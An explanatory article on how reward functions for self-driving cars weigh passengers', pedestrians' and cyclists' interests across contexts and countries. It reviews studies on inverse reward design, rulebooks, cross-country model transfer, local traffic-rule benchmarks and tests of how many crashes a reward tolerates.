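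Abouelazm and colleagues suggest using reward machines to manage the changes. A reward machine divides a task into stages, each with its own reward, and specifies what moves the car from one stage to the next. It could record that the car has already earned a reward for entering a region, so that crossing back and forth would not earn it again. But designers still have to define the stages, and Abouelazm and colleagues warn of the risk of dividing driving into too many. In 2024 they knew of no such transition mechanism for driving.

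### Contexts that nobody listed

Suppose designers have agreed that a pedestrian's weight should be 1 on streets where pedestrians make up 10% of the people and 3 on streets where they make up 50%. The car then enters a street where they make up 30%.

A straight line through the two known points is

w(p) = 0.5 + 5p

where p is the share of pedestrians, so the weight at 0.3 is 2. A step function that stays at 1 until the share reaches 0.4 and then jumps to 3 fits the known points equally well, but gives a weight of 1 at 0.3. At the earlier crossing, where the car should stop if the weight is above 1.6, the line makes it stop and the step makes it drive on. A list of separate rewards does no better, since 0.3 is exactly halfway between the two listed streets and neither is the closest match.

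More data from the two known kinds of street wouldn't help, because both functions already give the same weight there. People would have to judge a street where the share of pedestrians is 0.3, or explain why the weight should rise with that share at all. Having more people waiting isn't a reason to raise the weight, because the sum already counts each person's wait. If the reason is that some streets are mainly for walking, the function should take the street's purpose as its input instead of the share of pedestrians.

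Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed a method for this kind of ambiguity. They treat the reward a designer writes as evidence of what she wants, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind. If w* stands for the weights she really wants and w̃ for the weights she writes down, they assume that

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × average true score)

The average true score measures how well the robot drives with the written weights in the design situations, judged by w*. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β means the designer is better at choosing weights. Working backwards with the rules of probability gives a range of plausible values for w*. Any two rewards that lead to the same driving in the design situations fit the evidence equally well, as the line and the step do.

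"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on Lavaland, a simulated grid with a target, dirt, grass and, in the test maps only, lava. The designer's reward sends the robot to the target and discourages it from crossing grass, but omits lava because the design map had none. A robot that follows the written reward may drive through the lava. A robot using the paper's method considers that the designer might have wanted a penalty for lava, and goes around it. In harder tests, the robot received 50 raw measurements of the ground instead of labels. It still avoided lava when the designer had based the reward directly on these measurements, but all the methods did much worse when the reward relied on a classifier that had never seen lava.

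The range of plausible rewards doesn't determine which action to take, so the robot also needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. According to *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), it can choose the action with the best worst case or compare each action with a baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the choice of baseline can determine the result. At the crossing, driving on is worth 8 − 5w more than stopping, which is +3 if the weight w is 1 and −2 if it is 2. The car stops if stopping is the baseline, because driving on could turn out 2 points worse, but it drives on if driving on is the baseline, because stopping could turn out 3 points worse.

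Someone therefore has to decide what the car does by default when it is unsure how much a person's interests count. Giving way is the better default at a crossing, since a few seconds' delay usually matters little to the passenger and the pedestrian can't object. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot also avoids good things that are new to it. A car that treated every unlisted street as dangerous would be very slow in a new town. They expect that asking the designers further questions will be important, and a company could ask them about the streets where plausible rewards differ most.

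### Combining rewards from several places

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same idea to make rewards easier to write. Designers usually look for one reward that works in all their test environments, and fixing the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues' method lets designers write a separate reward for each environment, then finds common rewards that would score the robot's behaviour highly in every environment.

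A company can find out whether a reward weight has to vary between places by checking whether the acceptable ranges overlap. Suppose that in a country town with few pedestrians, any pedestrian weight from 0.5 to 5 makes the car drive well, and a designer writes 1. In a busy city only weights from 2 to 4 work, and a designer writes 3. The different numbers don't necessarily mean that people in the two places want different things. Any weight from 2 to 4 suits both places, so the company doesn't need a context-aware weight. If the town instead needed a weight below 1.5, no single weight would work, and a compromise of 1.8 would be wrong in both places.

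Ratner and colleagues compared the two approaches in studies with 30 people designing rewards for a simulated grid and 60 designing them for a robot arm. The arm had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing one. Combining the separate rewards also led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. Regret is how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible score.

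How much separate design helped depended on the task. In further tests on the grid, which had five types of terrain, it helped most when each environment contained three or four of them. With only two types, the trade-offs were easy under either method, and with all five, the designer had to consider everything at once under both. Separate design saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

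The researchers think the method could help engineers write rewards for self-driving cars, but these studies did not involve driving. The participants also saw the behaviour they were supposed to produce, so they didn't have to decide what good behaviour was. The method helps a company express the same values in different places, but it assumes that one true reward exists, so it can't settle a disagreement between two cities about how much a pedestrian should count.

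### Predicting weights from the situation

A car can also learn from human driving how the weights should change. In *Driving Style Encoder*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to update a planner's reward weights during a drive. In each planning cycle, the planner generates many possible courses and measures 15 features of each, such as acceleration, jerk, distance from the middle of the lane and closeness to kerbs. The network uses these measurements and the actions in each course to predict the 15 weights for the next cycle. Training adjusts its predictions so that courses close to the human driver's become more likely.

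The researchers recorded three drives through the centre of Hamburg and tested the network on four kinds of road situation. They compared it with rewards fitted separately to each situation, and with a method that sorts driving into clusters and mixes their rewards. They measured how far the planner's chosen course was from the human driver's.

| Situation | Result for the predicted weights |
|---|---|
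| Sharp turns | 21% closer to the human course than the clusters |
| Stopping, starting and turning at lights | 21% closer than the clusters |
| Stopping and starting at lights | 13% closer than a reward fitted to this situation, and about the same as the clusters |
| Following a lane | Further away than both alternatives |

So predicted weights helped where the demands on the driver kept changing and hurt on simple stretches, where the network varied the weights too much. The tests covered only about 190 to 230 planning cycles per situation on one route, so the percentages might be quite different elsewhere.

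The method can fit a planner to situations that nobody has labelled in advance, but it helps much less with deciding whose interests should count. The researchers turned off the planner's prediction of what moving road users would do, and none of the 15 features measures delay to someone outside the car. Many of the features describe a driving style, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, that suits some roads better than others. If the network learned weights for other people's interests in the same way, it would also copy any bias in whom the drivers yielded to.

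Rosbach and colleagues also average the weights over recent cycles to avoid sudden changes, but this delays the car's response to a new context. If a car averages over its last ten cycles, nine-tenths of the average still comes from the previous road one cycle after the car turns into a school street. It would be safer to let the weights on other people's safety rise immediately and fall slowly.

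### Leaving the weights open until the drive

Multi-objective learning keeps outcomes separate instead of fixing their weights before training. For example, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* trains a single policy under many weightings, so the operator can change the weights later without retraining it.

In an invented example, a car can drive in three ways. The first saves passengers 10 minutes a day but doesn't reduce pedestrians' waiting. The second saves passengers 6 minutes and pedestrians 5, and the third saves passengers 3 and pedestrians 6. If a passenger's minute has a weight of 1, the first is best when a pedestrian's minute has a weight below 0.8, the second between 0.8 and 3, and the third above 3. A policy trained across this range of weights can learn all three.

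Adjusting the weights can't produce every reasonable compromise. A way of driving that saved passengers 7.5 minutes and spared pedestrians 2.5 would never have the highest total, whatever the weight, yet a city might prefer it as a compromise between the first two. Adding a limit on pedestrians' waiting time could make the car choose it.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy this way over 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in a simulator called Gigaflow. Each simulated world had up to 150 road users, including pedestrians and cyclists. The same policy controlled all of them, but each had its own random weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and moving smoothly. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against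 the traffic. Each could observe only its own weights, so the policy had to cope with road users whose weights it couldn't observe.

The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without using their training data. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. So one policy can learn many priorities and still drive well, at least in simulation. The benchmarks didn't test whether anyone could choose suitable weights for a particular city.

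Sisask and colleagues checked whether the weights in their smaller version of this system had the intended effect. Cars with low collision weights did collide more often: pairs in which both cars had weights below 0.1 made up only 1 per cent of all pairs but were involved in 8 per cent of the collisions. But raising the weight on leaving the road above about 0.25 had no further effect. A regulator that demanded a higher weight might therefore not change how the cars drive, so it should also test their behaviour.

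An operator can adjust only the interests that were in the reward during training. Sisask and colleagues gave their policy no reward for letting pedestrians cross. It stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39 per cent of their test scenarios, and an operator had no weight to raise to improve this. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for passing people waiting to cross.

Other developers have adopted the approach in part. *Pictura* (2026) describes a reward with eleven terms and randomises most of their weights for each simulated driver at the start of every episode. It also penalises exceeding the speed limit by more than 2 metres per second, or about 7 kilometres an hour. If that margin is fixed, raising the weight on speeding for a region with stricter rules would still not penalise a car that is 5 kilometres an hour over the limit. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reuses most of Gigaflow's reward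 terms but not its random distribution of weights.

Jaeger and colleagues point out that this flexibility might also require more training data, because the system learns many policies at once. Their system scored 93.1 on one benchmark, close to Gigaflow's 93.8, with a thousandth of the data. The two systems differ in other ways, so the random weights may explain only part of the difference in data. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* adds that designers who randomize the weights must find a good distribution of them instead of a single good set.

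Random weights help the policy cope with varied traffic, but the simulated drivers may still not behave like people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play to maximise a reward can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. To address this, it rewards behaviour that is likely under a model of human driving. That could make the car easier to predict in one region and harder in another, depending on whose driving the model was trained on.

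A policy with open weights would work well with a short public table of weights for each context. The car would recognise its context, look up w(c) and drive with those weights. A city could change a number in the table without waiting for a new policy, and anyone could see what had changed. The policy would need training episodes in which the weights change mid-drive, though, or it might react badly when they changed at a city boundary.

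### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

A rulebook ranks driving rules by priority instead of weighting them, so the car considers a lower rule only when its options do equally well on the higher ones. Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks for self-driving cars in 2019, with law, ethics and local culture in mind. As Abouelazm and colleagues describe them, the car looks for the action that violates the rules least, given their priorities. People can set the order themselves or learn part of it from data.

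Regions can then share the same rules but rank them differently. Suppose a car is behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The rules are to leave the cyclist 1.5 metres of space, to stay on its side of the line and to avoid delay.

| Option | Room it fails to leave | Crosses the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.7 m | No | None |
| Cross the line to pass | None | Yes | None |
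| Wait behind her | None | No | 20 seconds |

Suppose a car behind a cyclist ranks three goals: giving her room, not crossing the line, and avoiding delay. If it ranks them in that order, it waits. If giving her room still comes first but avoiding delay comes second, it crosses the line to pass her. If not crossing the line comes first, avoiding delay second, and giving her room last, it squeezes past. A cyclist can understand these three rankings much more easily than three sets of weights, and can see at once which one puts her last.

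A strict order also has problems. If avoiding delay ranks above not crossing the line, the car would cross it to save even one second. Designers can set a threshold, such as ignoring delays under ten seconds, but then they are choosing numbers again. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an earlier strictly ordered system whose designers had to tune a threshold for each objective by hand. A rulebook can leave some rules unranked, which avoids false precision, but the car then needs another way to choose when those rules conflict.

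Rulebooks are therefore most useful for priorities that no amount of saved time should override. They are less useful for dividing small delays between a passenger and a pedestrian, where a fair split depends on how long each would wait. A car could use a rulebook to prevent injury and obey the law, then use weights to choose among the remaining options.

A car may need to break a rule it should normally follow, such as by crossing a solid line when a parked lorry blocks the lane. In 2024, Daniel Bogdoll and colleagues combined a rulebook with reinforcement learning, using a reward that changes with the situation so that the car can learn controlled exceptions to traffic rules. They reported that the cars completed a high proportion of complex scenarios. Learning these exceptions is different from reordering the rulebook by region, which changes which rules usually take priority.

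Each exception needs a precise condition. "Cross the line when the lane is blocked" could apply to a parked lorry, a queue at a traffic light or a slow cyclist. Crossing is reasonable for the lorry and wrong for the queue, and for the cyclist it depends on local law. Also requiring the oncoming lane to be clear for long enough protects oncoming drivers, who gain nothing from the exception.

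## Does a reward made in one region work in another?

A company entering a new country can look up whether its cars may cross a solid line to pass a cyclist, but it is harder to find out whether its reward function suits the people there. This is partly because the reward only scores what the rest of the software detects and predicts, so a car that drives badly after a move may have a good reward and a fault somewhere else. The table covers a hypothetical company that takes a car from California to Tokyo.

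| What has to carry over | How it could fail in Tokyo | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of signs and road users | The car misses a Japanese stop sign, which is an inverted triangle | Pictures of Japanese streets |
| Prediction of what others will do | It expects drivers to make room when they won't | Recordings of local traffic |
| Rules | It turns at a red light, which California usually allows and Japan usually forbids | The traffic code |
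| Weights | It counts a pedestrian's wait for less than it should there | Evidence of what people mind, and a judgement about how much each person counts |

Faults in the first three rows can look like faults in the fourth. Suppose the reward subtracts 50 points for driving past a stop sign without stopping. If the car doesn't recognise the Japanese sign, it doesn't include the penalty when it calculates the reward for driving through. It then drives through just as it would if the weight were zero, and raising the penalty to 500 points wouldn't change that.

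A car could also get the first three rows right and still have unsuitable weights. Good driving in California wouldn't reveal this, because weights that work in known contexts don't determine what the weights should be in a new one.

### Inferring weights from local drivers

Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate local reward weights from recordings of local drivers, but several sets of weights can explain the same driving, and people with the same weights drive differently in different traffic. Economists and computer scientists call this an identification problem.

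In an invented example, a driver stuck behind a slower car can change lanes. She minds the effort and risk as much as losing k seconds, so she changes lanes only if it saves more than k seconds. In country A, traffic is heavy and the lanes move unevenly, so changing lanes saves 8 seconds. In country B, traffic flows freely and changing lanes saves 3. If k is 5 for everyone, drivers in A change lanes and drivers in B don't. The same would happen if k were 2 in A and 10 in B, so recordings of these drivers establish only that k is below 8 in A and above 3 in B.

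If a researcher knew that drivers in both countries had the same k, she could combine the recordings and conclude that k lies between 3 and 8. Several theoretical results rely on this idea. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) say that the true reward fundamentally cannot be identified from behaviour in a single fixed environment. They prove that a learner who can choose the environments and watch the same agent in each can recover the reward as fully as theory allows with a small number of experiments.

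*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) studies agents who usually choose the better action but sometimes choose a worse one. With suitable units, such an agent's reward has the form

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ follows, and γ is how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. V(s), which nobody can observe, is how good it is for the agent to be in situation s. Any choice of V gives a reward that explains the behaviour equally well. For example, a driver who slows down before a roundabout may dislike going fast there, or may not mind the speed but expect trouble afterwards.

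A second agent with the same reward but different traffic provides a second equation, with a different P. If the two environments differ in the right way, only one reward fits both, apart from a constant that doesn't affect decisions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this to more than two agents and points out that the recovered reward can then train a policy for any environment where the same reward applies. It also proves that identification can fail when there are exogenous variables (circumstances the agent's actions don't affect, such as weather).

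These results assume that the agents share a reward, so researchers who treated German and Chinese drivers as the two agents would be assuming what the comparison is meant to find out. The 2022 paper suggests a way around this, because a single agent whose environment changes over time would also work. Researchers could record drivers on the same German road at rush hour and at midday, infer their weights from both recordings, and do the same in China before comparing the two countries.

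In the lane-change example, drivers in A might change lanes to save 6 seconds but not to save 5, which would put their k between 5 and 6. If drivers in B did the same, the two countries would have similar weights after all. If drivers in B changed lanes only to save at least 10 seconds, the weights would really differ. The comparison still works only if people value their time equally at rush hour and at midday, and someone late for work may not.

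### A German model in China and the United States

Lu and colleagues, whose recordings from three countries came up earlier, used them to test whether a driving model can move between countries with very little local data. They describe a driver's choice with the formula

Q(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) · w

Q is the total reward a driver can expect after taking action a in situation s. Ψ is a list of twelve numbers that summarise what tends to follow the action, and w holds a weight for each number. The dot stands for their weighted sum. Lu and colleagues call Ψ the driving archetype and treat it as common to drivers everywhere. They call w the driving culture.

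The researchers first trained a neural network to produce Ψ from the German recordings, with every weight set to 1. For each new country, they kept Ψ fixed and fitted only the twelve weights, using 1.33 per cent of the Chinese data or 2.2 per cent of the American data. If those percentages refer to distance driven, that is about 87 kilometres in China and 111 in the United States, compared with 44,475 kilometres of German driving.

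The model receives a car's speed, its acceleration and its time to collision in eight directions at four consecutive moments. It outputs the car's next forward and sideways acceleration. Training rewards it for matching the human driver's acceleration.

Lu and colleagues compared the refitted model with the unchanged German model and with models trained only on local data. The table gives the errors in time to collision, measured against the recorded drivers in 100 randomly chosen cases.

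| Model | Error in China | Error in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| German model with refitted weights | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
| German model, unchanged | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
| Local model trained on 80% of the local data | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |
| Local model trained on 30% of the local data | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |

The refitted model also changed lanes about as often as local drivers did. Local models trained on 5 per cent of the data changed lanes in 53 per cent of Chinese trajectories and 56 per cent of American ones, compared with about 30 per cent for the drivers. Refitting reduced the reported error in speed in both countries, but in the United States the error in acceleration rose from 0.40 metres per second squared with the unchanged German model to 0.46 with the refitted one.

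The first two rows of the table are the fairest comparison because both use the same method. They suggest that a little local data can make a model resemble local drivers more closely. The comparison with the local models is less informative because those are LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for sequences, and had no German data to start from. A better test would train an LSTM on the German data and then adjust it with the same small share of local data. Without that test, the advantage over the local models could come from separating archetype and culture, or from starting with a large amount of driving data.

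Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Lu and colleagues report a speed error of 0.004 metres per second for the refitted model in China, yet the model's average speed for the most aggressive third of drivers is 0.3 metres per second too high, so the smaller figure can't be a typical error per driver. In another comparison, the errors for forward speed and forward acceleration are identical within each country, although the two are measured in different units. This looks like a copying mistake.

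The experiment scores a model by how closely it drives like local drivers, so a model that keeps a safe distance scores worse wherever people tailgate. It doesn't test whether cars should copy tailgating or whether the resulting drive is good for anyone. It also covers only highways, so the model learns nothing about how to treat pedestrians.

The twelve weights also don't correspond to anyone's interests. None has a name such as delay or comfort, because training determined what the twelve numbers in Ψ measure. A regulator comparing the Chinese and German lists couldn't tell which gave more weight to passengers' time.

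Differences in traffic can also end up in the weights, because Ψ depends on what usually happens after an action, and that varies between countries. Suppose that pulling into a small gap in Germany leads to 2 units of hard braking, and each unit lowers a driver's reward by 3, so the move lowers it by 6. In another country, the driver behind makes room, so the same move leads to only 1 unit of braking. Drivers there mind braking just as much, so the move lowers their reward by 3. If the model keeps the German figure of 2 units, it can match their behaviour only by lowering the weight on braking from 3 to 1.5. Drivers in the second country would then seem to mind hard braking half as much as German drivers do, when the real difference is that other drivers make room for them.

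### Congestion in the recordings

The traffic differed greatly between the three sets of recordings. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes the German recordings, made with a drone at six sites around Cologne in 2017 and 2018, always in sunny, windless weather. It compares them with the American highway recordings, made at two sites in California in 2005 and 2006.

| | German recordings | American recordings |
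|---|---|---|
| Length | 16.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Lanes in each direction | 2 to 3 | 5 to 6 |
| Trucks | 23% of vehicles | 3% of vehicles |
| Distance driven by all vehicles | 45,000 km | 5,071 km |
| Time driven by all vehicles | 447 hours | 174 hours |
| Lane changes per vehicle | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Dividing distance by time gives an average speed of 101 kilometres an hour in the German recordings and 29 in the American ones. The American roads had a speed limit of 105, but no vehicle averaged more than 75. The Chinese recordings come from a collection that deliberately focuses on congestion, and *PPTNet* (2025) also gives their average speed as 29 kilometres an hour. So the Chinese and American drivers were mostly in slow traffic, unlike the German drivers.

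Krajewski and colleagues partly attribute the lower rate of lane changes in Germany to lighter traffic and fewer lanes. Drivers on a two-lane motorway have only one other lane to move into, whatever their driving culture. The American recordings are also more than a decade older than the German ones, so even a real difference in habits could be due to the period rather than the country.

Measurement errors add to the problem. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the original American data contain many tracking errors, including apparent collisions and physically unrealistic accelerations. Researchers have published a smoothed version, but it doesn't fix all the errors. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, American drivers accelerated at 1.1 to 1.4 metres per second squared on average, depending on driving style, and Chinese drivers at 0.2 to 0.4. A roughly fourfold difference would be surprising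 between drivers in equally slow traffic. Some of it may come from the tracking software, and a model fitted to the data would reproduce those errors as if they were part of how Americans drive.

Researchers could test how much the refitted weights reflect congestion by using data from a single country. They could take the archetype from fast German traffic and refit the weights to a small sample of slow German traffic. If the weights changed about as much as they did between Germany and China, there would be little reason to say they represent a culture. China and the United States would also be a better pair to compare than Germany and China because their average speeds are almost equal, although the roads and years would still differ.

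### Local rules in six countries

Traffic rules are easier to move between countries than a reward's weights are, because governments publish the rules. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests whether vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text, know and apply local traffic rules. Some recent driving systems build on such models. The test has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about street scenes in China, Japan, Singapore, Britain, India and the United States.

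Ma and colleagues chose 13 kinds of situation in which national rules, enforcement or road layouts differ, such as turning on red, bus lanes and crossings without signals. They searched public driving recordings for matching scenes and wrote questions whose wrong answers would often be right in another country. The questions cover recognising what is in a scene, predicting what others will do, planning the car's next move, and knowing the region's rules. The prompt never names the country, so the model must infer it from signs, number plates and other clues.

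The table gives the recognition scores of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| | United States | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule in the prompt | 97.0% | 74.7% | 16.4% |
| Relevant rule in the prompt | 90.4% | 64.7% | 82.4% |
| After further training, no rule in the prompt | 95.9% | 82.1% | 97.2% |

Guessing among four options would score about 25 per cent, so the model did worse than chance in Japan. One would expect this if the model detected the sign but gave it the meaning it has in another country. Adding the Japanese rule to the prompt raised the score by 66 points. But adding the relevant rule lowered the scores for the United States and China, so extra text can also interfere with answers a model already gets right.

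Ma and colleagues classified about 500 mistakes made by InternVL3-8B, another open model, and by a version of it with further training. For the original model, they attributed 84 per cent of the sampled errors in Japan and 77 per cent of those in India to the model not having learned the local rule or not applying it. So a car that fails in Japan may need better information about local rules more than a better camera. They tested no closed commercial models and none with more than 12 billion parameters, so larger models may already have learned more of these rules.

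Supplying an irrelevant rule from the same country's handbook cut InternVL3-8B's score on planning questions from 81 to 65 per cent. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that models trust a rule without checking whether it fits the scene. However, with no rule, the model's average score across the six countries is about 77 per cent when it answers immediately and about 68 when it reasons step by step first, as the prompts with rules require. The irrelevant rule was therefore only slightly worse than no rule under a similar prompt. The experiment didn't test the more dangerous mistake of supplying a relevant rule from the wrong country, such as the American rule on red lights in Japan.

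The further training in the last row of the table is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's answers. Here both start as copies of the same model, but only the teacher's prompt includes the country's handbook, with the country's name removed. The student therefore learns to apply the rules without having the handbook in its prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score rose from 57.9 to 75.7 per cent, and InternVL3-8B's from 61.0 to 77.3.

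These gains don't show that either model can handle a country it wasn't trained on. Ma and colleagues used all 5,053 questions for the distillation, then tested the models on the same questions. They kept the correct answers out of the training, but included questions from every country. To test generalisation, researchers could train the models on five countries and test them on the sixth. The result is still useful to a company that knows where its cars will operate, because it can train its models on those countries' handbooks in advance.

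The benchmark also tests how well a model answers questions, not how well it drives, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. With the picture removed, InternVL3-8B still answered 48.5 per cent of the questions correctly, partly because slowing down or giving way is often the right option. A car that slowed down or gave way by default would stop too often. A model can learn from a handbook that it must give way at a crossing, but no handbook specifies how many seconds of a passenger's time a pedestrian's comfort is worth.

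### Looking up rules during a drive

A car could also consult the handbook while it drives. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, built a system called LLaDA that does this with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. LLaDA takes the current plan, a description of the scene, any unexpected event and the text of the local driver's handbook. GPT-4 picks one or two keywords, which LLaDA uses to find the relevant paragraphs. GPT-4 then revises the plan based on those paragraphs.

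In one example, a car in New York is about to turn right on a red light, and someone honks. The system finds the New York rule against turning on red and cancels the turn. The same turn would be legal in San Francisco if the car first stopped and gave way.

To test the system, Li and colleagues took a planner they had trained on recordings from Singapore, where people drive on the left, and moved it to Boston, where they drive on the right. The planner chose a path for the next three seconds, and they compared it with the path the human driver had taken.

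| | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore planner in Boston | 0.63 m | 0.58% |
| The same planner with LLaDA | 0.62 m | 0.56% |

The one-centimetre gain is tiny, and Li and colleagues give no margin of error for it. They also didn't test a planner trained on Boston data, so their results don't show how much performance the Singapore planner lost in Boston. The loss may have been small over three seconds, because the recorded scene already places the car on the correct side of the road. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the planner did, so the collision rate doesn't account for how they would have reacted.

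Li and colleagues also asked 24 people to judge the system's instructions in eight situations. About 70 per cent of the time, they judged that the instruction strictly followed the local law. That rate is too low for a car to act on the instructions unchecked. Three-quarters of the participants were from the United States, so many were judging compliance with foreign rules from an extract.

In one published example, the system advises moving to the right when an emergency vehicle approaches from behind on a German motorway. In slow or stopped traffic, German law requires cars in the left lane to move left and all others to move right, which opens a path between them. A car in the left lane that followed the advice would move into the emergency vehicle's path.

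The system was too slow in 2024 to run continuously in a moving car, and it depended on accurate descriptions of the scene. Faster models could fix the speed problem. Meanwhile, a company could run such a system before its cars enter a country, have lawyers check the rules it finds, and store them as limits on what the car may do. The car then wouldn't have to look up rules while driving, but someone would have to update the limits whenever the law changed.

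### When companies enter new countries

Waymo developed its cars in American cities and has since taken them to Tokyo and London. Wayve began in Britain and has since tested its system in the United States, Germany and Japan. These moves change the signs, the law and the behaviour of other drivers at once, and most also change the side of the road, so they are harder tests than a set of multiple-choice questions.

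But a successful launch shows only that the whole system works after the company has adapted it. Engineers may have added local recordings, corrected the predictions, written new rules and changed the reward weights. If a company announces that its cars needed little local data, that could be true of steering and braking but not of how the cars treat people at a crossing. Even a low crash rate in London wouldn't show that reward weights chosen in California treat London's pedestrians fairly, because a car can avoid hitting pedestrians and still make them wait too long.

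A company could find out which parts needed to change by replacing them one at a time. Suppose reviewers in a new city count the car's poor decisions per 1,000 kilometres, with these invented results:

| Version of the car | Poor decisions per 1,000 km |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40 |
| With local sign recognition | 25 |
| With local predictions as well | 12 |
| With local rules as well | 6 |
| With local weights as well | 5 |

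In this city, nearly all the trouble came from recognition, prediction and rules, and the original weights worked well. A company that had started by changing the weights might have mistaken the other faults for a difference in values. The order in which the company makes changes can affect the results, since better predictions help little if the car can't read the signs, so it should try more than one order. It should also test early versions in simulation or with a trained driver ready to take over, because people in the new city shouldn't be put at risk while the company finds the car's faults.

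## How can anyone tell whether a reward serves the people it should?

Testing a car in a new city relies on reviewers to judge which of its decisions are poor. They will probably agree about a missed stop sign, but a passenger may be comfortable with a pass that the cyclist finds far too close. Knox and colleagues reported finding no research on measuring how well a utility function conforms to its stakeholders' interests, and they proposed eight checks as a start. Two compare the scores of whole drives with what people want, and anyone with the reward formula can do them on paper, without training a car.

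### Ranking drives

The preference-order test takes two drives, A and B, that people agree how to rank. The utility function passes if

G(A) < G(B) whenever people think A is worse than B

Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives normally and crashes halfway to its destination. They assumed that any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten rewards they examined closely, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score.

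Under one of the ten rewards, for example, a car driving straight at 5 metres per second gains 5 points every tenth of a second for its speed and loses 0.1 for the time. The car loses 10 points for a collision, but it earns them back in a little over two-tenths of a second. A parked car only loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second, so almost any drive scores better than staying parked, even if it ends in a crash.

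### How many crashes a reward allows

A reward can score a crash below staying parked and still make very dangerous driving worthwhile. The indifference test finds the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same value:

G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose a 10-kilometre trip scores 1 if the car arrives, 0 if it stays parked and −100 if it crashes halfway. If p is the probability of arriving, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when p − 100(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 100/101, or 100 successful trips for every crash. Those trips cover 1,000 kilometres and the crashed one covers 5, so driving scores better than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 1,005 kilometres. At that rate, a car driven 15,000 kilometres a year would crash about 15 times a year.

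If the designer wanted no more than one collision per 800,000 kilometres, the penalty would have to be about 80,000. That would be too low for shorter trips, because with a reward of 1 for arriving, it would allow a collision every 80,000 kilometres on 1-kilometre trips. Making the reward for arriving proportional to the length of the trip would fix this.

All nine rewards allowed more crashes per kilometre than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States would have. Knox and colleagues estimated the teenagers' crash rate from American data and multiplied it by 37 to account for the alcohol. The strictest reward, from the LeTS-Drive system for driving through crowds, still allowed about 2,000 times that rate. One reward was for a racing video game, which real-world standards don't fit. All nine came from research published by 2021, so the results don't apply to today's robotaxis,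 whose rewards are mostly secret.

Researchers have a reason to keep collision penalties low. A car crashes constantly when it starts learning, and with a realistic penalty it may learn only to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty in stages to its true value. Either approach can help the car learn without leaving the final penalty too low.

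### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams told Knox and colleagues that they tuned their rewards by trial and error, which would probably catch a car that drove in circles to collect points. But this tuning can also fit the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training. If the team then trains the car for longer, or another team uses the reward with a better algorithm, the car may score well in ways nobody saw during tuning.

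Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when designers learn something about what they want by watching the car. For example, a team might notice that its car stops so late at crossings that pedestrians step back, and realise that the reward should have taken their fright into account. Changing the reward for that reason makes it a better measure of how well the car drives, but changing it only because one algorithm learns faster that way does not. In both cases the engineers stop when they are satisfied, even though pedestrians may still object to how the car drives.

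### Later rewards

No later survey appears to have applied these two tests to a comparable set of rewards, so it is hard to say whether rewards have improved. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) penalises a collision by 200 points, 20 times as much as the reward above. But at each step, the car also earns points equal to its speed in metres per second, minus 0.1. At 8 metres per second, it earns back those 200 points in about 25 steps, or two and a half seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second, as is usual in the CARLA simulator. Under this reward too, a car that crashes halfway through a normal trip scores higher than one that stays parked.

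*Balancing Progress and Safety* adds a penalty for risk, based on the positions and movements of nearby vehicles and obstacles. Such a penalty can discourage a dangerous manoeuvre even when no collision follows. Someone would still have to calculate how much risk the whole reward allows.

In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from the eight checks, and they considered some of those impractical to do by hand for a task as complex as driving. As a first step towards automatic checks, they suggest software that generates critical traffic situations. Delavari and colleagues say that researchers usually compare only a few handwritten rewards and seldom study how a reward affects traffic as a whole. A car could therefore pass all its designers' tests and still delay the traffic behind it.

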